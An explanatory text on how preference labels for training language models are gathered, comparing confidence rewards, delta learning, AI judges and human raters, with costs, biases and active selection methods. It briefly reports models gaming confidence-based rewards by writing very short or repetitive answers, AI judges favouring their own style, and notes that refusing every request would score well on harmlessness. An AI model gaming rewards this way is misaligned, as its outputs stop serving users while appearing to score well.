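Confidence takes less computation to measure, because the model already calculates token probabilities as it writes the response. The simplest rule is to select the response with the highest probability, but this strongly favours short responses. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token response has a probability of 35% and a 50-token response has a probability of 0.5%.

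Averaging over tokens removes this advantage. One such measure, self-certainty, calculates how far the model's probabilities are from treating every possible next token as equally likely:

$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}(U \,\|\, \pi_t),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $U$ gives every token the same probability and $\pi_t$ is the model's distribution at step $t$. If the model had only two tokens to choose from, a 60–40 split would score 0.02 and a 90–10 split 0.51.

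He and colleagues trained the same small Qwen model with five rewards based on confidence or agreement, and all of them eventually made it worse. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers. Rewarding low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about the next token, led to repetition, because a phrase becomes easy to predict once the model has written it several times. The model deteriorated more slowly with rewards based on self-certainty or majority votes.

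They also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only raised the model's confidence in its original answer, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Selecting open-ended writing by the model's confidence tends to favour common phrases over unusual ones. Admissions of doubt may also score low, because they can be worded in many ways and the probability is divided among them. Crowd workers' shared liking for fluent, confident answers had a similar effect on Anthropic's early reward models, so replacing human rankings with confidence would not remove that bias.

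### Known differences between models

A developer often knows that one model is better than another and can mark the better model's responses as preferred without reading them. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that training on these preferences can improve a model that is already at least as good as the better of the two. The model learns from the difference, or delta, between the responses.

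The first test of the idea used something easy to count, the number of bold headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B normally averaged 5.9. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Using DPO to make it prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, with headings on almost every word. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1. DPO had taught the model whether to write more or fewer headings, but not how many to write.

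Geng and colleagues then tried the method on Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's assistant, starting from the supervised fine-tuned version with 8 billion parameters. The original preference data came from 271,000 prompts. Large models wrote the responses, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored them for about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with pairs from two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and always labelled the larger model's response as the preferred one. Training on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while training on the original data raised it to 63.0.

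On the new pairs, the size rule agreed with GPT-4o 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave 62.9, slightly less than training with the size rule. Because the comparison uses labels from an AI judge rather than people, and the benchmarks mostly test knowledge, mathematics, code and following instructions, the result doesn't show that model size can replace human judgment of tone or usefulness.

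The paper uses a simple geometric model to explain how two weak teachers can help a stronger student. It treats each teacher and the student as a direction, and measures quality by the cosine of the angle to the perfect direction. If the teachers have cosines of 0.3 and 0.2, subtracting the weaker from the stronger leaves a component of 0.1 in the perfect direction, which can help even a student already at 0.6. The teachers' mistakes add noise, but with many dimensions this noise rarely lines up with the student's own mistakes, so a suitable amount of training usually helps.

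Gains grew as the quality gap widened between the models that wrote the preferred and rejected responses, then levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale rated by GPT-4o. Training Tülu to prefer responses from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model to those from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions made Tülu worse. All three Qwen models were much stronger than Tülu, and DPO lowered the probability of both responses in each pair, so Tülu may have been unlearning good behaviour.

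Pan, Cai and colleagues had found that the quality of the chosen response matters much more than that of the rejected one. This may be compatible with Geng and colleagues' finding. In their experiments, changing the rejected response made little difference once the gap between the two responses was large enough, and improving the chosen response helped until it reached roughly the level of the model in training.

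The Allen Institute later used delta learning for its OLMo 3 models. The method needs no answer key and works for any kind of prompt, but each label is based only on which model is better on average, so it is wrong whenever the weaker model writes the better response. The model being trained can also learn any consistent difference between the two models, including differences in length or formatting that no user wants.

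### Which tasks suit which rule

| Task | Checkable answer | Meaningful consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Yes, with an answer key | Yes, if mistakes are scattered |
| Programming | Yes, as far as the tests go | Sometimes, by comparing what the programs output |
| Formatting instructions | Yes | Not needed |
| Translation | No single correct version | Yes, through similarity |
| Summaries | Individual facts only | On the main facts, but less on what to leave out |
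| Advice, stories and emotional support | Rarely | Rarely |

Many requests belong in more than one row. For example, a program can confirm that every sentence of the goldfish poem starts with "g", but six dull sentences that start with "g" would also pass.

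## AI judges compared with human raters

An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores responses in place of a human rater. Unlike a correctness check or a majority vote, it can handle almost any task, including advice and stories. Developers can train a reward model on its choices and then continue as in RLHF, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

### How an AI judge labels a pair

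Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used Google's PaLM 2 model to compare two summaries of a Reddit post. The prompt contained instructions, the post and both summaries, and ended with "Preferred Summary=". They then took the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to add up to 100%. If the model gave "1" a probability of 45% and "2" 15%, the label would be 75% for the first summary and 25% for the second.

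Judges can favour a response because of its position, so the team ran every pair twice, in both orders, and averaged the results. Suppose a judge gives response A 80% when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The label is then 60% for A, and the reward model trains on

$$\text{loss} = -0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the reward model's predicted chance that A is better. The loss is lowest at $p = 0.6$, a gap of about 0.41 between the two rewards. A single click from a rater has no such stopping point, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

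The best prompt for summaries defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, and asked the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing. This raised the judge's agreement with human raters from 76.1% to 78.0%. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. The judge's size mattered more than the prompt. The largest PaLM 2 model agreed with raters 78.0% of the time, the next largest 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%.

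A judge can also replace the reward model. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 score each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. This avoids training a reward model on comparisons that later become outdated. In 60% of comparisons, raters preferred the resulting summaries to those from ordinary RLAIF with the same small judge. But the judge has to run throughout training. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA estimate that a judge that writes out its reasoning needs over 100 times as much computation per score as a reward model of similar size.

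### Constitutional AI

According to Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) was the first documented large-scale use of AI-written training data for RLHF. People write a list of principles, called the constitution, which includes questions such as whether an answer encourages violence. In the first stage, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it. After several rounds with different principles, developers fine-tune the model on the final answers.

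The second stage produces comparisons by giving a judge a prompt, two answers marked (A) and (B), and a principle. The judge picks the answer that is better and fits the principle more closely. Early versions compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. Judges now more often write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

In this method, people express their values through written principles instead of thousands of separate choices. But Anthropic's reward model was trained on a mixture of human and AI comparisons, so the project did not show whether AI labels could replace human ones.

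### What an AI label costs

In the summary experiment, each prompt had an average of 830 tokens and each explanation 61. Running both orders doubles this to 1,660 tokens of input and 122 of output. At GPT-4's 2023 prices of $0.03 and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, the label would have cost

$$1.66 \times \$0.03 + 0.122 \times \$0.06 = \$0.057,$$

or about a twelfth of Google Cloud's $0.67 for a human label on the same material.

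At an illustrative $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same label from an AI judge costs about half a cent, in line with Lambert's 2026 estimate of less than a cent. At that rate, 100,000 labels cost about $540, while the same number of human comparisons at $2.50 each would cost $250,000.

Longer conversations and more reasoning make AI judging more expensive. An average HelpSteer3-Preference pair, with its prompt and earlier conversation, has about 6,000 characters (roughly 1,500 tokens). With 500 tokens of instructions and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, judging it in both orders would cost about 3 cents at the same rates, still less than a fiftieth of the illustrative human price.

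### How often judges agree with people

Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on summary pairs where the human rater had been highly confident. These pairs were probably easier, which may explain why the judge's 78% agreement was higher than the 73–77% that OpenAI had measured among people on the same dataset. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the best prompts reached 69.1% agreement for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

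Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, made a more even comparison using general requests. They took the majority choice of three crowd workers and measured how often another crowd worker and a set of AI judges agreed with it. The crowd worker agreed 66% of the time and the judges 65%. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed 68% of the time.

AI judges can also be much more consistent than people. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) had two people who knew the field and an AI judge rate 30 pieces of feedback against written definitions. On whether the feedback was actionable, the two people agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.76, and the judge agreed with their average score at 0.79. The judge's agreement with itself across repeated runs was between 0.92 and 1.00. The first two figures have wide margins of error because there were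 only 30 items, and it is easier to agree with the average of two people's scores than with one person's.

An AI judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still be a poor substitute for them. Training averages out raters' individual mistakes, but if a judge makes the same mistake on every pair of a certain kind, the reward model will learn it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, note that researchers had no standard way to decide whether a model could replace human annotators, and propose a statistical test for this. The test needs only a modest number of human-labelled examples, but people still have to label them for each new task.

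### Position, length and familiar style

When shown each pair of responses in both orders, the largest PaLM 2 judge picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and in 94% of those cases it picked the first response. The smallest judge did so for 56% of pairs, and in those cases it almost always picked the second. Averaging the results from the two orders largely removes this position bias, but the labels for such pairs then contain little information about which response is better.

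Both people and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, so replacing raters with a judge doesn't remove this bias. In AlpacaFarm, the average response grew from 278 characters to 570 when a reward model chose the best of 16. In the summary experiment, summaries grew from 132 characters to 161 after training on human labels and to 164 after training on AI labels.

AI judges also tend to favour their own style. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4 prefers its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. AlpacaFarm's results are consistent with this. Its judges, all built on OpenAI models, preferred GPT-4's answers to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, 79.0% of the time, compared with 69.8% for people. For ChatGPT's answers, the figures were 61.4% and 52.9%. However, the gap may reflect strengths that the crowd workers missed, and the judges favoured another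 old OpenAI model, Davinci001, less than people did.

This bias matters most when an AI judge also evaluates the finished model. A model trained on AI labels has an advantage there because it has learned to produce outputs that AI judges rate highly. A model trained on people's choices can have a similar advantage when the same people evaluate it.

### The same pairs with human and AI labels

The cleanest way to compare human and AI labels is to have people and an AI judge label the same pairs of responses, then train the same model separately on each set of labels. Lee and colleagues did this with the smallest version of PaLM 2, using the largest as the judge. AlpacaFarm did it with Meta's LLaMA 7B. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train a fine-tuned model on labels from either people or GPT-4o.

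| Work and task | AI judge | Comparisons | Evaluator | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summaries | PaLM 2 | About 92,000 in total | People | 73% | 71% |
| Lee and colleagues, helpful dialogue | PaLM 2 | Over 40,000 | People | 64% | 63% |
| Lee and colleagues, harmless dialogue | PaLM 2 | Over 40,000 | People | 76% harmless | 88% harmless |
| Dubois and colleagues, general requests | GPT-4 | 10,000 | People | 55% | 50% |
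| Xu and colleagues, dialogue | GPT-4o | Full dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.7% | 49.2% |
| Xu and colleagues, summaries | GPT-4o | Full dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.2% | 59.2% |

Except for harmless dialogue, the last two columns show how often the evaluator preferred the trained model's response to a baseline's. The baseline was Davinci003 in AlpacaFarm and the supervised fine-tuned model in the other two projects.

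In Google's experiment, raters preferred the model trained on AI labels (RLAIF) to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, so the two kinds of label did equally well. The reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices, with 74.2% accuracy on summaries compared with 79.3% for those trained on human labels, yet people liked the resulting summaries about as much. A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the assistant trained with it.

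AI labels did better than human labels on harmlessness, even though the AI judge agreed with the original human labels on only about 70% of pairs. The crowd workers' labels were noisy, and a consistent judge may have given a clearer signal about what to avoid. Harmlessness is a narrow measure, since an assistant that refused every request would also score well.

In AlpacaFarm, the LLaMA model started with a win rate of 44%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 50% with GPT-4's labels and to 55% with human labels. With 805 test requests, the five-point gap is about as large as its 95% margin of error, so chance may explain part of it. The human evaluators apparently came from the same small pool of crowd workers who had labelled the training data, which could have favoured the model trained on human labels.

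The dialogue result from Xu and colleagues is stronger evidence for human labels. Training on GPT-4o's labels did not improve on the starting model, even though the evaluator was another AI judge, which might have been expected to favour AI labels. But the human labels in this project were probably cleaner than ordinary crowd work. The project's reward models predicted held-out human choices on HH-RLHF up to 91.8% of the time, whereas Google's models trained on human labels reached 72–76% on the same dataset.

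On summaries, AI and human labels came within two points of each other in both projects, perhaps because an AI judge can check a summary against its source. The dialogue results differed between the projects, but the cause is unclear because the judges, human labels and evaluators all changed too.

A smaller test suggests that the training method can also change the outcome. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, to relabel pairs from HH-RLHF. Human evaluators preferred the model trained on the probe's labels to one trained on 50,000 original labels when the training method was IPO, a relative of DPO, but they preferred the model trained on the original labels when it was DPO. The probe's labels clearly beat random ones with DPO, which seems to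 be more sensitive than IPO to wrong labels.

Human evaluation is rarely done at scale because it is expensive. Covering every model and method in one project would have taken about 20,000 human judgments, or $50,000 at $2.50 each. People evaluated six comparisons, and in each an AI judge preferred the same model as the human raters.

### Human checking in Skywork-Reward-V2

Other experiments measure the quality of reward models instead of the assistants trained with them. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* project compared several ways of cleaning up public preference data before training a reward model on it. The average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when language models checked the labels and by 2.3 points when people did.

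A second test shows where the human advantage came from. It started from a reward model that scored 71.0, and the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task, the qualities users would want and guidance on labelling | 72.1 | 1.1 |
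| Also search engines, AI assistants and strict rules for checking | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided human judgment may be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from careful checking. Annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run code, but they made the final decision.

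The experiment therefore compared people who had tools with language models that apparently lacked them. It doesn't show what a current AI judge could do with a search engine and a way to run code. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also suggests that its AI judges may have been too weak.

### Reward models trained on HelpSteer3

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on several datasets, starting each model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which mostly measure whether a reward model can tell correct responses from incorrect ones.

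| Training data | Who labelled it | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference, languages other than English | People | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, general, science and code | People | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, everything | People | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | People | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM-Preference | People and AI | 76.3% | 66.9% |
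| Skywork-Preference | People and AI | 73.6% | 64.9% |

The datasets labelled only by people did better, but their prompts and responses also differ from those in the other datasets, so the labels may not be the reason. The size of the lead depends on which part of HelpSteer3 is used. With the whole dataset, the lead over INF-ORM-Preference is only about two points on each test.

Human labels can also fail to match what a benchmark measures. A reward model trained only on HelpSteer3's code comparisons scored just 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding problems. NVIDIA asked raters to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while JudgeBench is based only on correctness.

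Wang and colleagues then used two of the reward models to train assistants. The reward model trained on languages other than English had scored higher on RM-Bench, but its assistant scored only 69.8 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests with an AI judge. The English reward model's assistant scored 87.0. The English reward model was also much more easily swayed by length. Its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8% when the incorrect response was the longer one, while the other model's fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. An AI judge that favours long answers might have rewarded this, so the gap on Arena Hard may overstate the difference in quality.

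### Noise and bias

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisier than AI preference data but less biased. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of noise but not of bias.

Suppose a developer wants to know how much better a detailed answer is than a brief one, on some reward scale. Each human label gives the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. AI labels have almost no random error but always favour the detailed answer by 0.1. The expected squared errors of the two averages are

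$$\text{human: } \frac{1}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{AI: } 0.1^2 = 0.01.$$

The average of $n$ human labels is more accurate than the average of any number of AI labels once $n$ exceeds $\sigma^2/b^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the human errors and $b$ is the AI judge's bias. With $\sigma = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, this threshold is 100 labels. Halving the bias to 0.05 raises it to 400.

If the brief answer is really better by 0.05, the AI labels will show the detailed answer ahead by 0.05, and buying more of them won't correct the error. Averaging enough human labels will put the brief answer first.

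Whether 100 labels is a lot depends on the question. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons contains plenty of evidence about a general question such as response length, but it may contain only 30 comparisons about how to answer a certain kind of legal question. The AI labels would be more accurate on that legal question, with an error of 0.1 compared with a typical error of 0.18 for the human labels.

The example also assumes that people have no bias. If they share a bias of $h$, their squared error is $h^2 + 1/n$, and the number of labels they need to beat the judge rises to

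$$n > \frac{1}{0.01 - h^2}.$$

At $h = 0.08$, that is about 278. If people are at least as biased as the judge, they never catch up with it. Lambert's rule therefore holds best where raters have little shared bias, and less well where they share a liking for long, fluent or flattering answers.

AlpacaFarm provides some evidence for both halves of the rule. A single crowd worker's choice differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, while a single GPT-4 label differed from the majority of three other GPT-4 labels only 10% of the time. Yet the human labels trained the better model. Dubois and colleagues also made AI labels deliberately noisy by using 13 judges and reversing a quarter of the choices. These labels differed from their majority 43% of the time, and training on them left the model at 43%, about where it had started. Training on human labels, which were nearly as noisy,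 raised it to 55%, so the human labels seem to have contained useful information that the AI labels lacked.

Bias is easy to miss when the same judge labels the training data and evaluates the result. When GPT-4 did both in AlpacaFarm, stronger optimisation never appeared to make the model worse. With human labels and human evaluators, the win rate rose and then fell as optimisation increased.

### Why companies still buy human comparisons

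Lambert writes that academic work often finds that AI preference labels perform about as well as human ones, but that leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data even though they had the strongest models.

These purchases are weak evidence that human labels train better models, because companies also need people to evaluate models, write tasks and check AI judges. Some have legal reasons to use human labels, since OpenAI's terms can restrict the commercial use of datasets labelled by GPT-4. A large company may also pay for a gain too small for an academic experiment to detect.

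One explanation for the parity in published research is that AI judges have already learned from human labels, so a developer who uses them is reusing old human data. Google's experiment limits this explanation, because its PaLM 2 judges had been through instruction tuning but not reinforcement learning, and their labels still matched human ones on summaries. A general-purpose judge also seems to lack something that preference data can supply. In a test of predicting real people's choices, GPT-4o was correct 67.7% of the time, while a Skywork reward model with only 8 billion parameters, trained on data that people had helped to clean up, was correct 77.3% of the time.

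Companies may also want behaviour that no existing judge has learned to recognise, such as a new personality for an assistant. Lambert says nobody has studied whether human data gives finer control in such cases. In the Skywork results, showing language models similar human-labelled pairs improved their labelling by 0.9 points. This suggests that a judge can learn part of a new standard from examples, though people still have to label the first pairs.

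Differences in taste are harder for a judge to learn. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gave a language model some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and asked it to predict the rest. The model was right 61.6% of the time on average, and for about a fifth of buyers it did no better than chance. The paper describes this accuracy as too low for the model to replace people. Some buyers may have chosen inconsistently, so even a perfect judge might not have come close to 100%.

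Specialist knowledge is probably becoming a weaker reason to pay human raters, at least where answers can be checked. On JudgeBench's questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, GPT-4o chose the correct response 59.8% of the time, not far above chance. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model released in early 2025, reached 86.2% at its highest effort setting. Experiments with GPT-4 or GPT-4o as the judge therefore understate what newer judges can do on such questions. The JudgeBench results are weaker evidence of how well newer judges grasp taste or unwritten professional habits.

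### Rubrics

Many of the specialists developers hire now write rubrics for an AI judge to apply. Lambert describes a prompt that asks a museum curator for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition about ancient mysteries. The rubric has ten criteria, some of which are hard rules and others general principles. For example, the response must include exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and it should convey a sense of mystery.

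During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes several responses, a judge checks each against the rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One simple scoring method gives each criterion a weight and divides the points earned by the points available. Suppose a rubric has an essential criterion worth 5 points, an important one worth 3 and an optional one worth 1. A response that meets only the first two criteria earns 8 of the 9 points, a score of 0.89. If it also loses a point for a mistake listed in the rubric, the score falls to 0.78.

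With a rubric, a person decides what matters for a prompt, and a model judges whether each response has it. A rubric that takes half an hour to write costs $25 at $50 an hour. If the model uses it to score 1,000 responses, the human labour costs 2.5 cents per response. A rater paid $30 an hour who spends two minutes on each response would cost about $1 per response.

Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no answer key, and Lambert reports meaningful improvements in scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. By splitting a vague question into smaller ones, they reduce the influence of the judge's biases but don't remove it. Any competent judge can check whether a text includes five artefacts, but deciding whether it conveys mystery still depends partly on the judge's taste.

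Developers often have a language model write the grading rubric for each prompt, sometimes starting from a general rubric for the field. With one published set of instructions, the model writes 7 to 20 weighted criteria based on a question and an ideal answer. The rubric still reflects some human judgment if people wrote the ideal answer, but if a model wrote that too, the rubric mostly reflects the model's existing standards.

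A rubric also rewards only what its writer anticipated. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes human feedback as particularly useful for intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. A rater may find one of two condolence letters slightly cold without being able to say which sentence makes it so. A comparison records that reaction, but a rubric includes it only if someone can turn it into a criterion.

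## Choosing which comparisons people should label

A developer can combine human and AI labels. An AI judge can label most of a dataset cheaply, which leaves money for people to label the rest. How much the human labels add depends on which pairs people see. A human label that matches the judge's leaves the dataset unchanged, and on some pairs one person's choice is little better than random.

### Dividing a dataset between people and a judge

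*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes HyPER, an Allen Institute for AI method that decides which pairs go to people and which to a language model. It relies on MultiPref, a dataset of roughly 10,000 pairs labelled by both people and GPT-4. The researchers could therefore build versions of the dataset that differed in which pairs used the human label. They trained reward models on these versions and tested them on RewardBench.

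They then fitted a quadratic regression, a formula that predicts the RewardBench score from how many pairs of each kind people labelled. The kinds depend on features such as prompt length or the similarity of the two responses. Because the formula includes squared terms, the predicted gain from further labels of one kind can shrink or turn negative. Suppose that sending $x$ thousand complex prompts to people changes the score by $2x - 0.5x^2$ points. The first thousand adds 1.5 points, the second adds 0.5, and the third subtracts 0.5. The developer can use such a formula to predict scores for many possible mixtures without training a reward model on each, and then uses the mixture with the highest prediction.

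On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels trained a better reward model than human labels alone. Miranda reports similar patterns on three other preference datasets, HelpSteer2, AlpacaFarm and ChatArena. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity. This may be because simple pairs don't need a person, while the most complex ones are at least as hard for people as for a model.

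At $2.50 per comparison, labelling 37% of 10,000 pairs costs $9,250 instead of $25,000. But the researchers needed both kinds of label for all of MultiPref to fit the formula, so a developer saves money only if the formula also works on new data. The formula is also designed to produce a high RewardBench score, which imperfectly predicts how good an assistant the reward model will train.

### Sending people the doubtful labels

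RLTHF, developed by Xu and colleagues at Microsoft, is a method for finding mistakes in AI labels. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels. For each pair, the reward of the response GPT-4o rejected is then subtracted from the reward of the one it chose. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. If the gap is strongly negative, the label is reversed automatically. People label the doubtful pairs whose gaps are just above the cutoff for reversal.

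The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with the larger gaps. The process then repeats with the new model's scores. Xu and colleagues ran this process on a random quarter of each dataset, and in each round people labelled 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the full dataset. They stopped when people had labelled 6% of the full dataset for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues (about 9,700 labels) and 7% for OpenAI's Reddit summaries (about 6,500). The last reward model then relabelled the full dataset for DPO.

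The table gives the trained models' win rates against the supervised fine-tuned model, again with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the evaluator.

| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs (6–7%) | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with the same number of human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |
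| All human labels, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF came first on both tasks, but the last two rows show a problem with the 6–7% figure. Before the experiments, the team trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that conflicted with the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. The human labels used in RLTHF came from this corrected set. The 9,700 dialogue labels therefore contained information from all 161,000 original ones, which a developer starting without any labels wouldn't have.

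The correction also accounts for most of the advantage of human labels over GPT-4o's in this project. On dialogue, the original labels beat GPT-4o's by 1.8 points, and the corrected ones by 6.5.

Choosing the right comparisons for people to label helped little when the developer neither repeated the human labels nor dropped doubtful AI ones. In a test with the weaker GPT-4o mini as the judge, the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF started at 75.0%. After five rounds, it was 87.7% with the full method, 75.8% without those two steps, and 75.7% without any human labels. A few thousand human labels can easily be outweighed by many times as many AI labels unless the developer gives them extra weight.

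RLTHF can also miss systematic errors in GPT-4o's labels. If GPT-4o picks the longer response in nearly every pair, the reward model will learn that pattern and give those labels large positive gaps, so people will rarely see them. The software may even reverse the few labels in which GPT-4o correctly chose the shorter response. People do check a sample of the confident labels, but it contains less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 dialogue pairs. That is enough to catch widespread errors, but could miss a bias that affects one pair in fifty.

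### Choosing pairs for the information they give

RLTHF starts with a fixed set of pairs. In active selection, software picks the next pair for people to compare based on how much a reward model is likely to learn from their answer.

Suppose a reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer response A. It may have been trained on too little data to predict the preference, or on plenty of data showing that people are evenly split. Another label helps in the first case but adds almost nothing in the second. To distinguish them, researchers train an ensemble, a group of reward models with different random starting points. With too little data, half the models might predict 90% and the other half 10%. With plenty of data showing an even split, they would all predict 50%.

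If the $m$ models predict $p_1, \ldots, p_m$, with an average of $\bar{p}$, the expected information from one label is

$$H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the developer knew which model was right. The difference is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the divided ensemble and 1 − 1 = 0 for the unanimous one. A simpler measure is the variance of the predictions, which is 0.16 for the divided ensemble and zero for the unanimous one.

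In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team used variance to choose which pairs to label. For each prompt, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters writes 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model predict which response in each pair will be chosen, and the software selects the pair on which their predictions vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

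After every 64 comparisons, both the reward model and Gemma train on the results, so an improved Gemma generates the next responses. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched ordinary offline RLHF, which took every response from the starting model and used 200,000 comparisons. At $2.50 per comparison, the labels would cost less than $50,000 instead of $500,000.

But a simulator made all of these choices, not people. It was a reward model based on Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, and it also judged the finished models. It turned its scores into choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which the reward model in training also assumes. Real raters may have inconsistent preferences or get tired, and an ensemble might wrongly treat such noise as something worth learning.

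Some of the tenfold gain also came from frequent updates. Asghari and colleagues tested a version that updated just as often but chose its pairs at random, and it did much better than offline RLHF. Earlier methods of this kind tended to collapse after a while, which the team prevented by adding a small positive number to every training signal.

The paper also predicts a thousandfold gain, with a million choices matching a billion in offline RLHF. This is an extrapolation. The team fitted the curve

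$$\text{win rate} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to each method's results, where $n$ is the number of choices and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The experiments stopped at 200,000 choices, so a billion is 5,000 times beyond the data. Earlier work on active selection had reported gains of two to five times.

A company buying comparisons from a vendor would also struggle to follow this schedule. Vendors usually deliver weekly, but collecting 20,000 choices in groups of 64 means more than 300 updates, each of which has to wait for the raters. The method would suit a chatbot that can ask its own users to compare two replies. Asghari and colleagues also tested retraining after every 25,600 choices, which is closer to how companies buy data. This beat offline RLHF too, but the gain shrinks as updates become less frequent.

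### Which pairs are useful for which kind of training

Uncertain pairs can be a poor choice for DPO. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 open models answer each prompt and compared rules for choosing which two responses to label. It used the resulting data to train an assistant with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the assistant and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

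| How the rule chooses two responses | Assistant | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The most uncertain pair | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| The pair that could plausibly have the largest quality gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A probable best and a probable worst, with some randomness | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| A large Qwen model's response over a small one's, with no label | 13.7 | 10.0 |

For DPO, training on the most uncertain pairs gave worse results than training on random ones, while pairs with a large expected gap in quality gave far better results. With the two rules that select pairs with large gaps, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better assistant than 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed more data, about 40,000 pairs, to match the results of a full dataset without active selection.

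These results are weaker evidence about human labels than they seem, because an AI judge supplied all the labels. If software can predict a large gap in quality, it can usually predict the label too, and a label that the reward model predicts with 95% confidence carries only about 0.29 bits of information. The Qwen rule, a form of delta learning, produced the best assistant without any labels, although it did much worse with two other training methods. Much of the improvement in DPO therefore seems to come from finding two very different responses, which doesn't require a person.

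Human labels probably matter more for a reward model, which also has to put closer pairs in the right order. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that people should label the pairs whose winner is still undecided. Suppose the reward gap between A and B is somewhere from 0.5 to 3.5, and the gap between C and D is somewhere from −0.2 to 0.6. The first range is wider, but A wins anywhere in it, so the next label should go to C and D. Their rule scores each pair by

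$$\text{half the width of the range} - |\text{estimated gap}|,$$

which is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 for A and B and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for C and D, and it chooses the pair with the highest score.

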